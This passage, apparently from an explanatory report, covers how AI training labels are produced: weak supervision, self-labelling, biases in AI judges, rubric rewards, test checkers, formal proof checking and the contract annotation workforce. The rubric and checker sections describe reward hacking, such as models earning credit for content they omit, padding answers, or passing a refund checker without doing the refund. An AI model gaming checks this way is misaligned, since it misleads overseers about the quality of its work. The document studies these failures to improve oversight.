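Training on weak labels can work less well than prompting, even when the PGR is positive. If the strong model in the example could already reach 80% with a well-written prompt, training it on weak labels to reach 75% would give a worse result than the prompt, despite the PGR of 50%. Burns and colleagues found that for their largest models, a prompt with five correctly labelled examples was often competitive with training on gold labels.

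The strong models also copied some of their supervisors' errors. When the gap between the two models was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell before the strong model had seen all the labels once. Stopping at the peak would have helped, but finding it required gold labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and recommends avoiding excessive training and using a weak supervisor that is accurate and well calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right.

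In follow-up work, the research group EleutherAI tried several ways of improving the method, and only the one that rewards confidence showed possible signs of helping consistently. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) proves that a strong model can learn a task from a weak supervisor while keeping its general abilities, but the proof covers only simple two-layer networks.

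A model may also have more trouble outperforming human supervisors than small-model supervisors. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn much about human behaviour from human text, so annotators' errors may be easier for them to imitate than a small model's errors.

### Labels from the model itself

Developers might not need the weak supervisor if the strong model already has the knowledge. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had models label their own training data in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. Their method searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others. It also penalises contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same problem as correct.

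For example, the model might have to label these four statements true or false:

- Lying is more harmless than honesty.
- Honesty is more harmless than lying.
- Cheating on a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
- Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on its tests.

The labels false, true, false, true fit together because they all follow from an idea of harmlessness that the model learned from human text. The search starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or changes one at a time. It keeps changes that improve the overall score and, especially early on, some that don't.

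Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained Llama 3 models on labels from different sources and measured their accuracy on new examples:

| Task | Gold labels | Crowdworkers' labels | GPT-4o's labels | Model's own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this mathematical solution correct? | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true, or a common misconception? | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 90.9% |
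| Which reply is more helpful and harmless? | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | 79.7% |

Training on the model's own labels worked nearly as well as training on gold labels and better than training on crowdworkers' labels. On the blog posts, where five people averaged 60%, human labels would have limited the model's performance. But the crowdworkers' labels came from one person per pair, while the correct verdict in that test was the majority vote of four people. The method therefore predicted a group's opinion better than training on individual opinions did.

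The researchers also used the method to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, it scored as well as an assistant trained on Anthropic's regular human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and programming, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better.

The method can't discover preferences that the model has no reason to expect. Wen and colleagues invented a person who always prefers poems that mention the sun. With no human labels, the model identified the poems this person would like no better than chance. The researchers conclude that people still need to write the principles a model should follow and check that it interprets them as intended.

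*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) theorises that such methods work because they favour labels that fit what the model learned in its first stage of training, which keeps the model from learning the quirks of a small labelled set. The theory treats the search for labels as unsupervised, but the whole process as only partly unsupervised.

### Bias and shared errors in AI judges

The strongest objection to replacing annotators is that an AI judge may share the faults of the model it helps train. For example, it may favor its own answers. Choosing them often doesn't prove bias, though, because they may be better.

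Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two explanations. They collected 20 models' answers to 100 questions and kept pairs that two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored almost equally. They then compared how often each model chose its own answer with how often it chose a particular answer when other models had written both.

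Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. LongCat-Flash-Chat consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own in 19%, compared with a baseline of 42%. More capable models were not reliably less biased. Asking the models for separate verdicts on qualities such as accuracy and clarity reduced the bias by 31.5% on average.

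These figures depend on GPT-5 and Gemini correctly rating the answers as equally good. A model that rejects its own answer may have detected a fault that the other two did not. When three experts grouped a sample of difficult cases by quality, their groupings matched the automatic method's on about 80% of pairs. An earlier study, *Beyond the Surface* (2025), also used AI judges as its standard and found that writing style and training data both affect self-preference.

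Different judges can also make the same mistakes. Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, asked two people and five AI judges whether later papers had answered 90 research questions in astronomy. Mao measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

The leading models had a kappa of 0.60 with one another, but the AI judges had a kappa of only 0.17 to 0.26 with the professional annotator. If chance agreement were 40%, the leading models would have agreed with one another 76% of the time, and the judges would have agreed with the professional 50% to 56% of the time. Anyone who judged the models' accuracy by their agreement with one another would have greatly overestimated it.

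But the two people agreed with each other no better, with a kappa of 0.17. Mao concludes that the categories were too unclear for anyone to apply reliably, so the study is no reason to prefer either person's labels to an AI judge's. Yang and colleagues cite earlier results on ordinary chatbot answers, in which people agreed with one another 81% to 82% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time. An AI judge that disagrees with one annotator may therefore be doing no worse than a second annotator would.

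Luthra, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agentic Learning Harness Capabilities Without Labels via the Scaling Hypothesis*, studied security systems that learn from corrections, for example when sorting phishing emails from harmless ones. An AI judge about as strong as the system couldn't recognise verdicts that were better than its own. However, improvement measured by comparing the system's verdicts with a stronger model's went together with improvement on gold labels.

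This seems to conflict with Lee and colleagues' finding that a model can learn from a judge of its own size. The results probably differ because the tasks do. A judge needs no new knowledge to see that one summary is clearer than another, but if it lacks the information needed to identify an attack, it will think the correct verdict is a mistake. Where the strongest available model has reached its limit, better labels have to come from a person who knows more, or from evidence such as a test or an experiment.

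### The gold labels behind the results

Researchers could tell which labels trained better models only because they had a separate standard to test the models against. Lightman and colleagues had known final answers, and Lee and colleagues had human evaluators. Burns and colleagues needed gold labels to calculate the PGR, and they checked their methods against those labels many times during development. They held out GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks until later, to guard against choosing methods that happened to suit the labels they had been checking against.

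Some experiments relied partly on AI to judge their results. Wen and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to help establish which mathematical solutions were correct, and a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus to score their assistants. If that reward model overlooked the same kinds of errors that the assistant trained without human labels made, the test wouldn't have revealed them. DeepSeek had experts assess its model's best competition proofs, which is stronger evidence because the experts were not part of the automatic labelling.

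None of these experiments can show directly what happens on questions that nobody can yet answer. Researchers can imitate that situation by hiding known answers, but someone was able to answer those questions. Mao suggests waiting for the evidence instead, and in August 2026 published 200 research questions from four systems, to be scored against papers that appear between 2027 and 2030. People will still have to agree on what counts as an answer.

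## Rubrics, tests and proof checkers written by people

Developers can get more from an expert by asking for a standard instead of a gold label, which covers only one answer. The expert writes down what a good answer must contain or do, and a machine applies this standard to every answer the model produces. Some standards are general principles for all answers, some are rubrics for one task, and some are tests or formal statements that leave nothing to interpretation. Exact standards depend less on a machine's judgement, but they exist for fewer tasks.

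### Written principles

Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, the best-known method based on general principles, in 2022. It replaced human judgements of harmfulness with those of an AI judge that followed a short list of written principles. In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a principle and rewrites it. Developers then train the model to imitate the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes pairs of answers, the AI judge picks the one that better fits a principle, and developers use these comparisons to train the reward model. People still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness.

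Developers now publish much longer texts. The constitution that Anthropic released for Claude in January 2026 mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour Anthropic wants, and adds a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic says Claude uses the text to write training examples and rank possible answers. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, sets out whose instructions take priority when OpenAI, a developer and a user give conflicting ones. OpenAI has also trained reasoning models to recall its written safety policies and apply them before they answer.

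A few people can write a constitution, and anyone can read and criticise it. But its general principles leave out many of the facts needed to judge a particular answer. Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks about taking ibuprofen for a sore back. A principle that answers should be safe doesn't mention that the two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, so the AI judge has to supply that fact itself. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* treats constitutions and rubrics as the same kind of object at different levels of generality. A constitution is written before anyone has seen the question, but a rubric can be written for that question and name the bleeding risk.

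### How a rubric becomes a reward

An expert might write four criteria for the warfarin question, one with a negative weight. An AI judge then decides which criteria each answer meets.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that the combination can cause serious bleeding | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Advises asking a doctor or pharmacist about a safer painkiller | 3 | No | Yes |
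| Lists signs of bleeding that need urgent care | 2 | Yes | No |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin | −4 | Yes | No |
| **Total** | | **3** | **8** |

The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights. Answer A gets 3/10 = 0.3 and answer B gets 8/10 = 0.8. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) uses this formula and counts any negative total as zero.

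Other developers reverse the negative criterion, so that an answer earns four points for not telling the patient to stop taking warfarin. The maximum is then 14, and the rewards become 0.5 and 0.86. As a side effect, an empty answer earns 4/14, or 0.29, for avoiding the mistake.

The scores show that B is better than A, but knowing only that B is better isn't enough to recover the scores. Each answer can meet or miss four criteria in 16 ways, which gives 256 combinations for the pair, and B scores higher in 111 of them. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also points out that a comparison doesn't reveal which aspects of an answer are right or wrong. Models can suggest possible reasons afterwards. In *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which is about images, a model drafts five possible rubrics to explain each human comparison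 and keeps those that reproduce the verdict, but several different explanations can pass that test.

A total also hides which criteria an answer met. In the example, an answer that gives only the bleeding warning scores 5, and so does one that omits the warning but meets the second and third criteria. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by treating criteria like exam questions, which differ in difficulty and in how well they separate strong candidates from weak ones. The method estimates an answer's quality from the whole pattern of criteria it meets. Models trained this way met 1.7 percentage points more of the criteria than models trained on the weighted sum, a small gain based on one training run per condition. The method assumes that all the criteria measure a single underlying quality. It can't establish that the bleeding warning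 matters more to the patient than the other criteria, so an expert still has to decide that.

### What models learn from rubrics

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested rubrics as a source of training rewards at Scale AI, a company that sells training data. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which wrote 16 answers to each prompt for an AI judge to score. In one experiment, they trained the model on about 3,500 conversations from HealthBench, the medical test with rubrics written by physicians, and tested it on 1,000 others.

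| What the model learned from | Score on new conversations |
|---|---|
| Experts' answers, used as demonstrations | 20.4% |
| AI judge's scores from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| The same, with a reference answer to compare against | 31.7% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

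The model improved far more from training on physicians' rubrics than from training on experts' answers. However, the test favours rubrics because it scores answers against physicians' criteria. Gunjal and colleagues also tested on multiple-choice science questions, which can be marked without a rubric. Training on science rubrics improved those results by up to 7% relative to training on an AI judge's plain scores.

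Criteria that fit the prompt worked better than a fixed list of general ones, such as being concise and correct. Negative criteria written by a model made no difference to the final score. The researchers suggest that writing a good negative criterion means anticipating how the model will go wrong, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field.

Rubrics are also cheap to apply once someone has written them. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 80% of 402 prompts with expert-curated criteria, and paid about $12 for an AI judge to score its answers. The average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the prompts to 0.825 in the third, then fell in the last two. On the prompts held back from training, the best version scored 0.795, compared with 0.756 at the start.

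This gain is uncertain. The researchers chose the best of ten versions using the same 81 prompts on which they report the improvement, which tends to inflate the result. When they generated new answers and had a different AI judge score them, the gain was 0.023 instead of 0.039 and could have been due to chance. They don't explain why the training score fell. Developers can at least see a falling score and stop training, but it is harder to notice that training is going wrong when the score keeps rising.

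### Rubrics by experts and by models

In Gunjal and colleagues' table, the best model-written rubrics seem to do about as well as physicians' rubrics, but they drew on reference answers, which stood in for expert guidance. Without those answers, the score fell by about four points.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found a much larger gap. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that people had already compared, choosing difficult pairs, such as those where the worse answer was longer, tidier or more confident. Annotators wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing either answer. AI judges then chose between the answers with no rubric, with a rubric they wrote themselves, and with the human rubric.

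| AI judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Human-written rubrics raised the accuracy of seven model judges by an average of 26 percentage points over rubrics the judges wrote themselves. Generating more rubrics didn't help the models. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% (chance is 50%) however many it wrote, but reached 75% with just two human-written criteria.

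One user asked what the savings on 120,000 would be over 30 years, but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the answer to point out the missing rate and ask for it. The model-written rubric checked the arithmetic, so the judge preferred an answer based on a made-up rate of 3%. In another case, a user wanted a program to convert every possible database query from one language to another, which isn't realistic. The model-written rubric penalised the answer that said so.

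These results probably overstate the gap on ordinary prompts, because the researchers picked pairs likely to mislead a judge. The gold labels were also human preferences, and human-written criteria may match them partly because people share tastes. Newer models may write better rubrics. But in both cases, the models wrote criteria for carrying out the request and none for checking whether the request itself was faulty.

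In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) had a model write a rubric and then look for gaps in it. The model writes a deliberately bad answer whose faults the rubric might miss, a separate AI reviewer lists the answer's faults without seeing the rubric, and the relevant ones become new criteria. After two rounds, the correlation between how these rubrics and experts' rubrics ranked the same answers averaged 0.43 across four tests, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. This was the best of the six methods compared, but still modest. The researchers recommend that experts always review the rubrics.

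Existing human rubrics can help models write new ones. *RubricRAG* (2026) compares different ways of generating rubrics and reports correlations from 0.33 to 0.55. The correlation was highest when the model saw human rubrics for similar questions.

Experts' rubrics are imperfect too. Tkachenko and colleagues left out one test's chemistry questions because the experts' criteria were vague or inconsistent about numerical precision. An expert who edits a model's draft can focus on adding what the model lacks, such as a warning or a doubt about the question.

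### How models exploit rubrics

Training on a rubric can go wrong because the AI judge misapplies the criteria or because the criteria leave something out. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the two causes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge, and had three leading models re-check the results.

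With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward rose sharply while the re-checked score soon levelled off. In medicine, when the judge gave credit for criteria it had not credited before, all three re-checkers rejected 39% of these awards at first and 65% by the end. With the stronger judge, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, in similar proportions. They gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, treated something as stated when it was only implied, or accepted a related point in place of the right one. People who write rubrics can use this by splitting a criterion that asks for both a warning and an alternative into two, since the combined criterion is easier to misjudge.

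#### Credit for missing content

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) tested how much such awards depend on what an answer contains. The researchers took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it. As judges, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82% of cases and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 70%. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but both judges clearly gave credit for a lot of deleted content.

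In one case, a patient asked how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure and whether this depended on the region. The rubric required the model to ask where the patient lived. The model said only that guidelines differ between regions, and the judge gave it credit. Fan and Yoon show how a rubric's wording can cause this kind of error. A model can meet "considers the patient's location" with a vague remark, but it has to ask a question to meet "asks for the patient's location".

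A single false award can reverse what the model learns, because this kind of training compares each answer with the average for its group. Suppose four answers to the warfarin question deserve scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, for an average of 0.5. Training should make the last answer less likely. But if the judge wrongly credits it with the bleeding warning, its score rises to 0.7 and the average to 0.625. Training then makes that answer more likely, because it is above average, and makes the two answers that deserved 0.5 less likely, because they are now below average.

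#### Gaps in the rubric

A better judge can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues used the strong judge to train a medical model, then compared it with the original model. The three leading models preferred the trained model on 86% of prompts when they judged the answers with the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78% when they judged without them. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers were about one point more complete than the original's, but nearly three points less concise, about one point less relevant and almost one point less factually correct.

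The researchers think the rubrics rewarded adding material much more than they penalised errors. Criteria for including something carried 90% of the weight, while those that require the judge to verify a claim or confirm that something is absent carried about 9%. A model can gain points by adding facts, disclaimers and headings, and may lose none for the false statements it adds with them. Even in HealthBench's physician-written rubrics, 76% of the weight was on things to include.

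This imbalance is hard to avoid, because an expert can list the main things a good answer about warfarin must include, but nobody can list every false statement it might contain. The evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only a correlation, and the judges who preferred the original model were also AI. Still, as with Llama 2's near ties, the problem was not visible in the training data, and the researchers found it only by using a second standard.

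Developers have several partial remedies, though none supplies a criterion that people haven't thought of. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random selection of criteria at each training step, so the model can't rely on a fixed template. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) checks criteria with a program where possible, and shows the AI judge only what it needs to check the rest. Fan and Yoon give each criterion three scores, for whether the answer contains the required content, whether evidence supports it and whether it meets the requirement, and count only the lowest. Combined with other changes, this raised accuracy on a test of medical research questions by 6 to 20 points over ordinary rubric training.

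### Tests and simulated workplaces

When a program can check whether an answer is right, training needs no AI judge. The model attempts a task several times, and the program scores each attempt 1 or 0. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Gunjal and colleagues point out that it is the simplest case of a rubric, with one criterion and a weight of 1.

The task has to be hard enough that some attempts fail, but not so hard that all of them do. If two of eight pass, the average score is 0.25, so the passing attempts score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Task writers therefore have to find problems that the current model solves only sometimes, and replace them as it improves. A rubric gives partial credit, so it can separate eight answers even when all of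 them are imperfect. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which combining pass-or-fail rewards with rubric rewards worked better than using either alone.

Developers now apply this method to office work by building simulated workplaces, in which a model can send emails, edit files and change records without affecting anyone. The author of such a task has to supply:

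- an instruction, such as "Refund the customer who was charged twice for order 1042"
- a starting state, including the customer's message, the order records and other customers' orders
- the tools the model may use, and the limits on them
- a checker that inspects the state of the simulation afterwards
- a worked solution, to prove that the task is possible and that the checker accepts it

Writing the checker takes most of the expertise. Suppose a model is asked to refund a duplicate charge on order 1042, and the checker only looks for a refund on that order. The model passes if it refunds both charges, refunds every customer in the database, or writes "refunded" in the record without returning any money. If one of these is easier than the real task, training will favour it. A better checker confirms that the right customer got exactly one charge refunded and that nothing else changed.

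A checker can also be too strict. If it requires the word "duplicate" in the refund note, it rejects sound work over a detail that wasn't in the instruction, as the faulty programming tests described earlier did. A weak checker has a low detection rate, and an overly strict one has a high false-alarm rate. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments with small models, weak checkers usually did more damage than overly strict ones.

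Before training starts, authors can have someone try to pass the checker without doing the task, and have someone else solve the task in an unexpected but legitimate way. The first attempt should fail and the second should pass. Authors should also keep the checker and its records where the model can't change them. During training, someone has to read a sample of the attempts that passed, because an unknown trick would appear among them.

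### Proof checkers

Mathematics has the most exact standard. A mathematician writes a theorem as a formal statement in a language such as Lean, and a proof checker accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic, however convincing the proof sounds.

On November 20, 2026, Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) by the Lean and Mathlib communities. Reading it at ten seconds a line would take a person about 47,000 hours, or more than 23 years of full-time work. The Lean community certified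 the proof the day after its release, following several independent checks.

Nobody had to read the 17 million lines, because people only needed to make sure that the theorem was the right one. The hypothesis is about the zeta function, which takes a complex number s and returns another. In words, a formal version reads:

For every complex number s, if zeta(s) = 0 and s is not a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2.

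Small changes to this sentence would make the proof worthless. If the statement covered only values of s with a real part greater than 1, it would be trivially true, because the zeta function is never zero there. Lean would accept a short proof, but that proof would not help settle the Riemann hypothesis.

Reviewers also have to check the definitions behind the statement. In a formal statement, "zeta" has the library's definition, which may differ from the usual one in edge cases. Lean requires ordinary functions to have a value everywhere, so its mathematical library, Mathlib, sets 1/0 to 0. Mathlib also has to give the zeta function a value at s = 1, where it is normally undefined, and its statement of the Riemann hypothesis explicitly excludes that point. Finally, reviewers have to confirm that the proof adds no assumptions of its own, since a false one could make anything provable. A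 program can list the assumptions, and the list is short enough to read.

The checker could contain a bug, which is a reason to run more than one. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports separate computer checks of the proof and of a shorter, 76,000-line version released five days later. At ten seconds a line, a person could read the shorter version in about five weeks. Mathematicians may want to read it to understand the argument, but they don't need to do so to know that the theorem is true.

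Proof checking is the clearest case in which people can supervise work they could not have done. It depends on a statement that mathematicians agreed on long before the proof existed. Nobody has a comparable statement of what makes medical advice good or a contract fair.

### When the error is in the standard

The main objection to all these methods is that they only move human error from the verdict on an answer to the standard used to judge it. An annotator who overlooks a drug interaction when comparing two answers will probably leave it out of a rubric as well.

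The mistake may do even more damage in a criterion than in a comparison. In Rao and Callison-Burch's experiment, the model wrote about 12,800 answers in training, and the AI judge applied each criterion about 40 times. A wrong comparison skews training only once, and other annotators' verdicts may outweigh it, but more labels can't fix a wrong criterion because it skews training in the same direction every time it is applied.

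Supporters can reply that a standard is easier to get right because it is shorter than the work it is used to judge, many people can review it, and a correction applies to every later answer. In that experiment, correcting one faulty criterion corrects about 40 verdicts, whereas someone correcting 40 faulty comparisons would have to find each one.

The reply is convincing for the Riemann hypothesis. Its statement is a line or two long, specialists agree on what it should say, and other mathematicians use the same definitions in their own proofs, so they have a good chance of noticing a mistake. The reply also works for many tests, though authors often discover what a checker should have prohibited only after a model has done it.

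The case for human review is weaker for rubrics. Most rubrics in RubricBench have only four to six criteria, so they are quick to review, but a rubric can be short because it leaves a lot out. Reviewers are better at spotting a bad criterion than at noticing a missing one. Review can even remove good criteria. For RubricBench, two people wrote each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria they agreed on. This removes personal quirks, but it would also remove a good criterion that only one of them knew to include.

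A rubric written for one model's mistakes may miss those of its successor, especially if the successor was trained to satisfy that rubric. Developers can check for this by asking experts to compare the successor's high-scoring answers with an earlier model's answers, without showing them the rubric. If the experts prefer the earlier model's answers, as the AI judges did in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, developers can turn the experts' reasons into new criteria.

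## Reports from the annotation workforce

Tens of thousands of professionals now write rubrics, tests and ideal answers as contract work. Developers publish little about it, so most public information comes from journalists, leaked documents, job advertisements and the companies that supply the workers. The most detailed account is *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), which is based on interviews with more than 30 workers. Most of them asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

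These reports show what developers pay for, but not whether it improves their models. None of them includes a comparison of the work with gold labels or results from a model trained on it. People with a grievance may also be more willing to talk to a reporter, and some of the companies' figures come from documents meant for investors.

Developers have private evidence about quality. People in the industry told Dzieza that developers usually buy a batch of data, see how it affects the model, and then order more, change the request or stop. Repeat orders therefore suggest that some of this work helps, but outsiders can't tell which part.

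### What people are hired to do

Vendors such as Mercor, Scale AI and Surge AI hire contractors and sell their work to developers. The work goes through several people, and Dzieza found contractors doing each of these jobs:

- inventing prompts, including "stumpers" that the current model can't handle
- writing a rubric for each prompt, or grading other people's rubrics
- writing the ideal answer, or "golden output"
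- explaining each step towards that answer in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself
- grading models' answers against the rubrics

People are therefore still writing whole answers, three years after Meta stopped buying demonstrations for Llama 2. The contractors don't know whether developers train models to imitate these answers or only use them as references for grading. The difference matters because in Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, a model learned much more from rubrics based on reference answers than from imitating experts' answers.

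Some teams build the simulated workplaces described in the previous section. Mercor asks groups of lawyers, bankers or consultants to play a team in their own profession, with its own email, calendars and chat. Each group produces a hundred or more documents for an invented project, such as a mining company's plan to enter the data-centre business. A second team uses the documents to write tasks that a model fails, along with rubrics and ideal answers. One team was called Management Consulting World No. 133, which suggests there are many others.

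Questions that stump models get harder to write as the models improve. A contractor with a master's degree in linguistics told Dzieza that he had written three or four rubrics a week for a year. Late in 2025 the model began finding the right papers on any obscure theory or Indigenous language he asked about, and he was lucky to finish one a week. His colleagues had the same trouble, and the project ended. This is one person's account, but it fits the earlier point that a model learns nothing from a task it always solves.

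Less specialised work continues too. One former online tutor listened to recordings at a tenth of normal speed and marked, to the millisecond, when each person started and stopped speaking.

### From generalists to professionals

Dzieza attributes the demand for professionals to the limits of the older method of training chatbots on general graders' verdicts, which made them good at sounding clever but left them unreliable. Programming was the exception because a computer could test the programs. Developers then began paying professionals to write comparable standards for other fields.

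TechCrunch reported in December 2024 that contractors rating answers from Google's Gemini could no longer skip prompts that required specialist knowledge. They had to rate the parts they understood and note that they lacked expertise. Google replied that its raters also judge style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms.

The note makes this instruction less harmful than it first appears, if someone uses it. A developer could keep the annotator's rating for clarity and discard the one for accuracy. But if the developer combines the two into a single score, an annotator who can't tell whether an answer about a rare disease is true can still give it a high rating for its tidy layout.

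In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI laid off at least 500 of the generalists who trained its chatbot, Grok. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk's Startup xAI Is Laying Off 500 Employees* puts the annotation team at 1,500 before the cuts and about 1,000 afterwards. xAI planned to increase its team of specialists tenfold, and when asked for comment it pointed to a public post about hiring in many fields, according to Reuters' *xAI Lays Off Hundreds of Generalist AI Tutors* (2025). That growth may not have lasted, because *xAI Freezes Specialist Hiring for Grok Chatbot Amid Regulatory Pressure* (Miller, 2026) reported in June that xAI had stopped hiring specialists for Grok.

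#### Pay

Advertised pay varies widely. The highest rates below come from PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which draws on Bloomberg's reporting. The median comes from the job board AITraining.jobs (*AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, 2026), which collects advertisements from many platforms. The lowest rates come from Dzieza.

| Work | Hourly rate |
|---|---|
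| Civil rights attorney | up to $400 |
| Specialist in condensed matter physics | $170 |
| Software engineer | up to $120 |
| Median of 3,262 advertised rates | $50 |
| Copywriter | from $45 |
| Tagging the contents of Instagram videos | $21, later cut to $16 |

Pay in the same fields can differ widely between vendors. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* gives a median of $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners for US roles in law, medicine and finance. The two vendors may be advertising very different jobs, so the gap doesn't show that one of them underpays.

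Even at a high hourly rate, annotators earn little if they get few hours of work. *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times article republished by The Star, reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day. That comes to about $133 a day each, or less than three hours of work at $50 an hour. Some people do well, including a playwright who told Dzieza that the work brought in $10,000 a month.

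PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform for online studies and data work.

#### Mercor and its customers

Mercor's accounts give the best idea of how much developers spend on human work. The company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025, according to documents described in The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. About 91% of this came from companies that build AI models. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

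Zhidx's *The AI "Data Factory" Behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same documents, adds that contractors receive about two thirds of Mercor's revenue and that the company's sales in June were equivalent to $2 billion a year. Two thirds of that is about $3.7 million a day, which roughly matches the New York Times figure.

So spending on people at this vendor has grown quickly while models have improved. Some of that growth may be business taken from competitors, and developers may be buying fewer, more expensive labels. But the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that better models have already made human work unnecessary. Investors seem to agree. *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation* (Riley, 2026) reports that they valued Mercor at $20 billion in November.

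Mercor is also preparing for a different kind of demand. In July it bought Deeptune, which designs simulated workplaces for training. According to Zhidx, Mercor told investors that its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, would rise from 33% in the second quarter of 2026 to 56% in 2030. If that forecast is right, a smaller share of revenue will go to the experts. Mercor still says experts are irreplaceable in complex, high-stakes fields such as law.

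Relying on so few customers makes the work unstable. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026. When one customer withdraws, thousands of contractors can lose their projects regardless of how good their labels were.

### What OpenAI's contractors see and rate

People also still judge ordinary conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, used leaked instructions and real prompts to describe how OpenAI has hundreds of contractors read ChatGPT users' chats. Each task has three stages:

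1. The contractor reads the user's prompt, sometimes with the whole conversation.
2. The contractor summarises what the user seems to want.
3. The contractor rates and critiques several answers written by ChatGPT.

The contractors look for answers that are accurate, helpful, clear, natural and suitably warm. They mark answers down for presenting ChatGPT as human and for sycophancy, which OpenAI's tests missed before the GPT-4o update of April 2025.

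The written summary is useful because annotators have always had to guess what an unknown customer wanted. If two annotators disagree about an answer, OpenAI can use the summaries to check whether they understood the request differently. It can then tell a disagreement over taste from a misreading, which it couldn't do from their comparisons of the answers alone.

More context makes the guess easier but exposes more of the user's life. Contractors don't see usernames, but they sometimes see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include where the person lives. OpenAI told Cox that a model removes personal information before contractors see a chat, and acknowledges that this filter makes mistakes. Some users had asked ChatGPT to keep the conversation private. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

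Meta faced similar questions a year earlier. It told Fortune (2025) that it deliberately limits the personal information contractors see, but lets them see some in projects that personalise its AI.

### Annotators who secretly use AI

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) appeared a week after the first article and covers other OpenAI projects, which can include more than 10,000 contractors. Two of the three contractors interviewed said that people had been fired for using AI. One of them called using AI the surest way to get fired quickly. Another had used AI and shared a termination letter that questioned the "authenticity" of the work.

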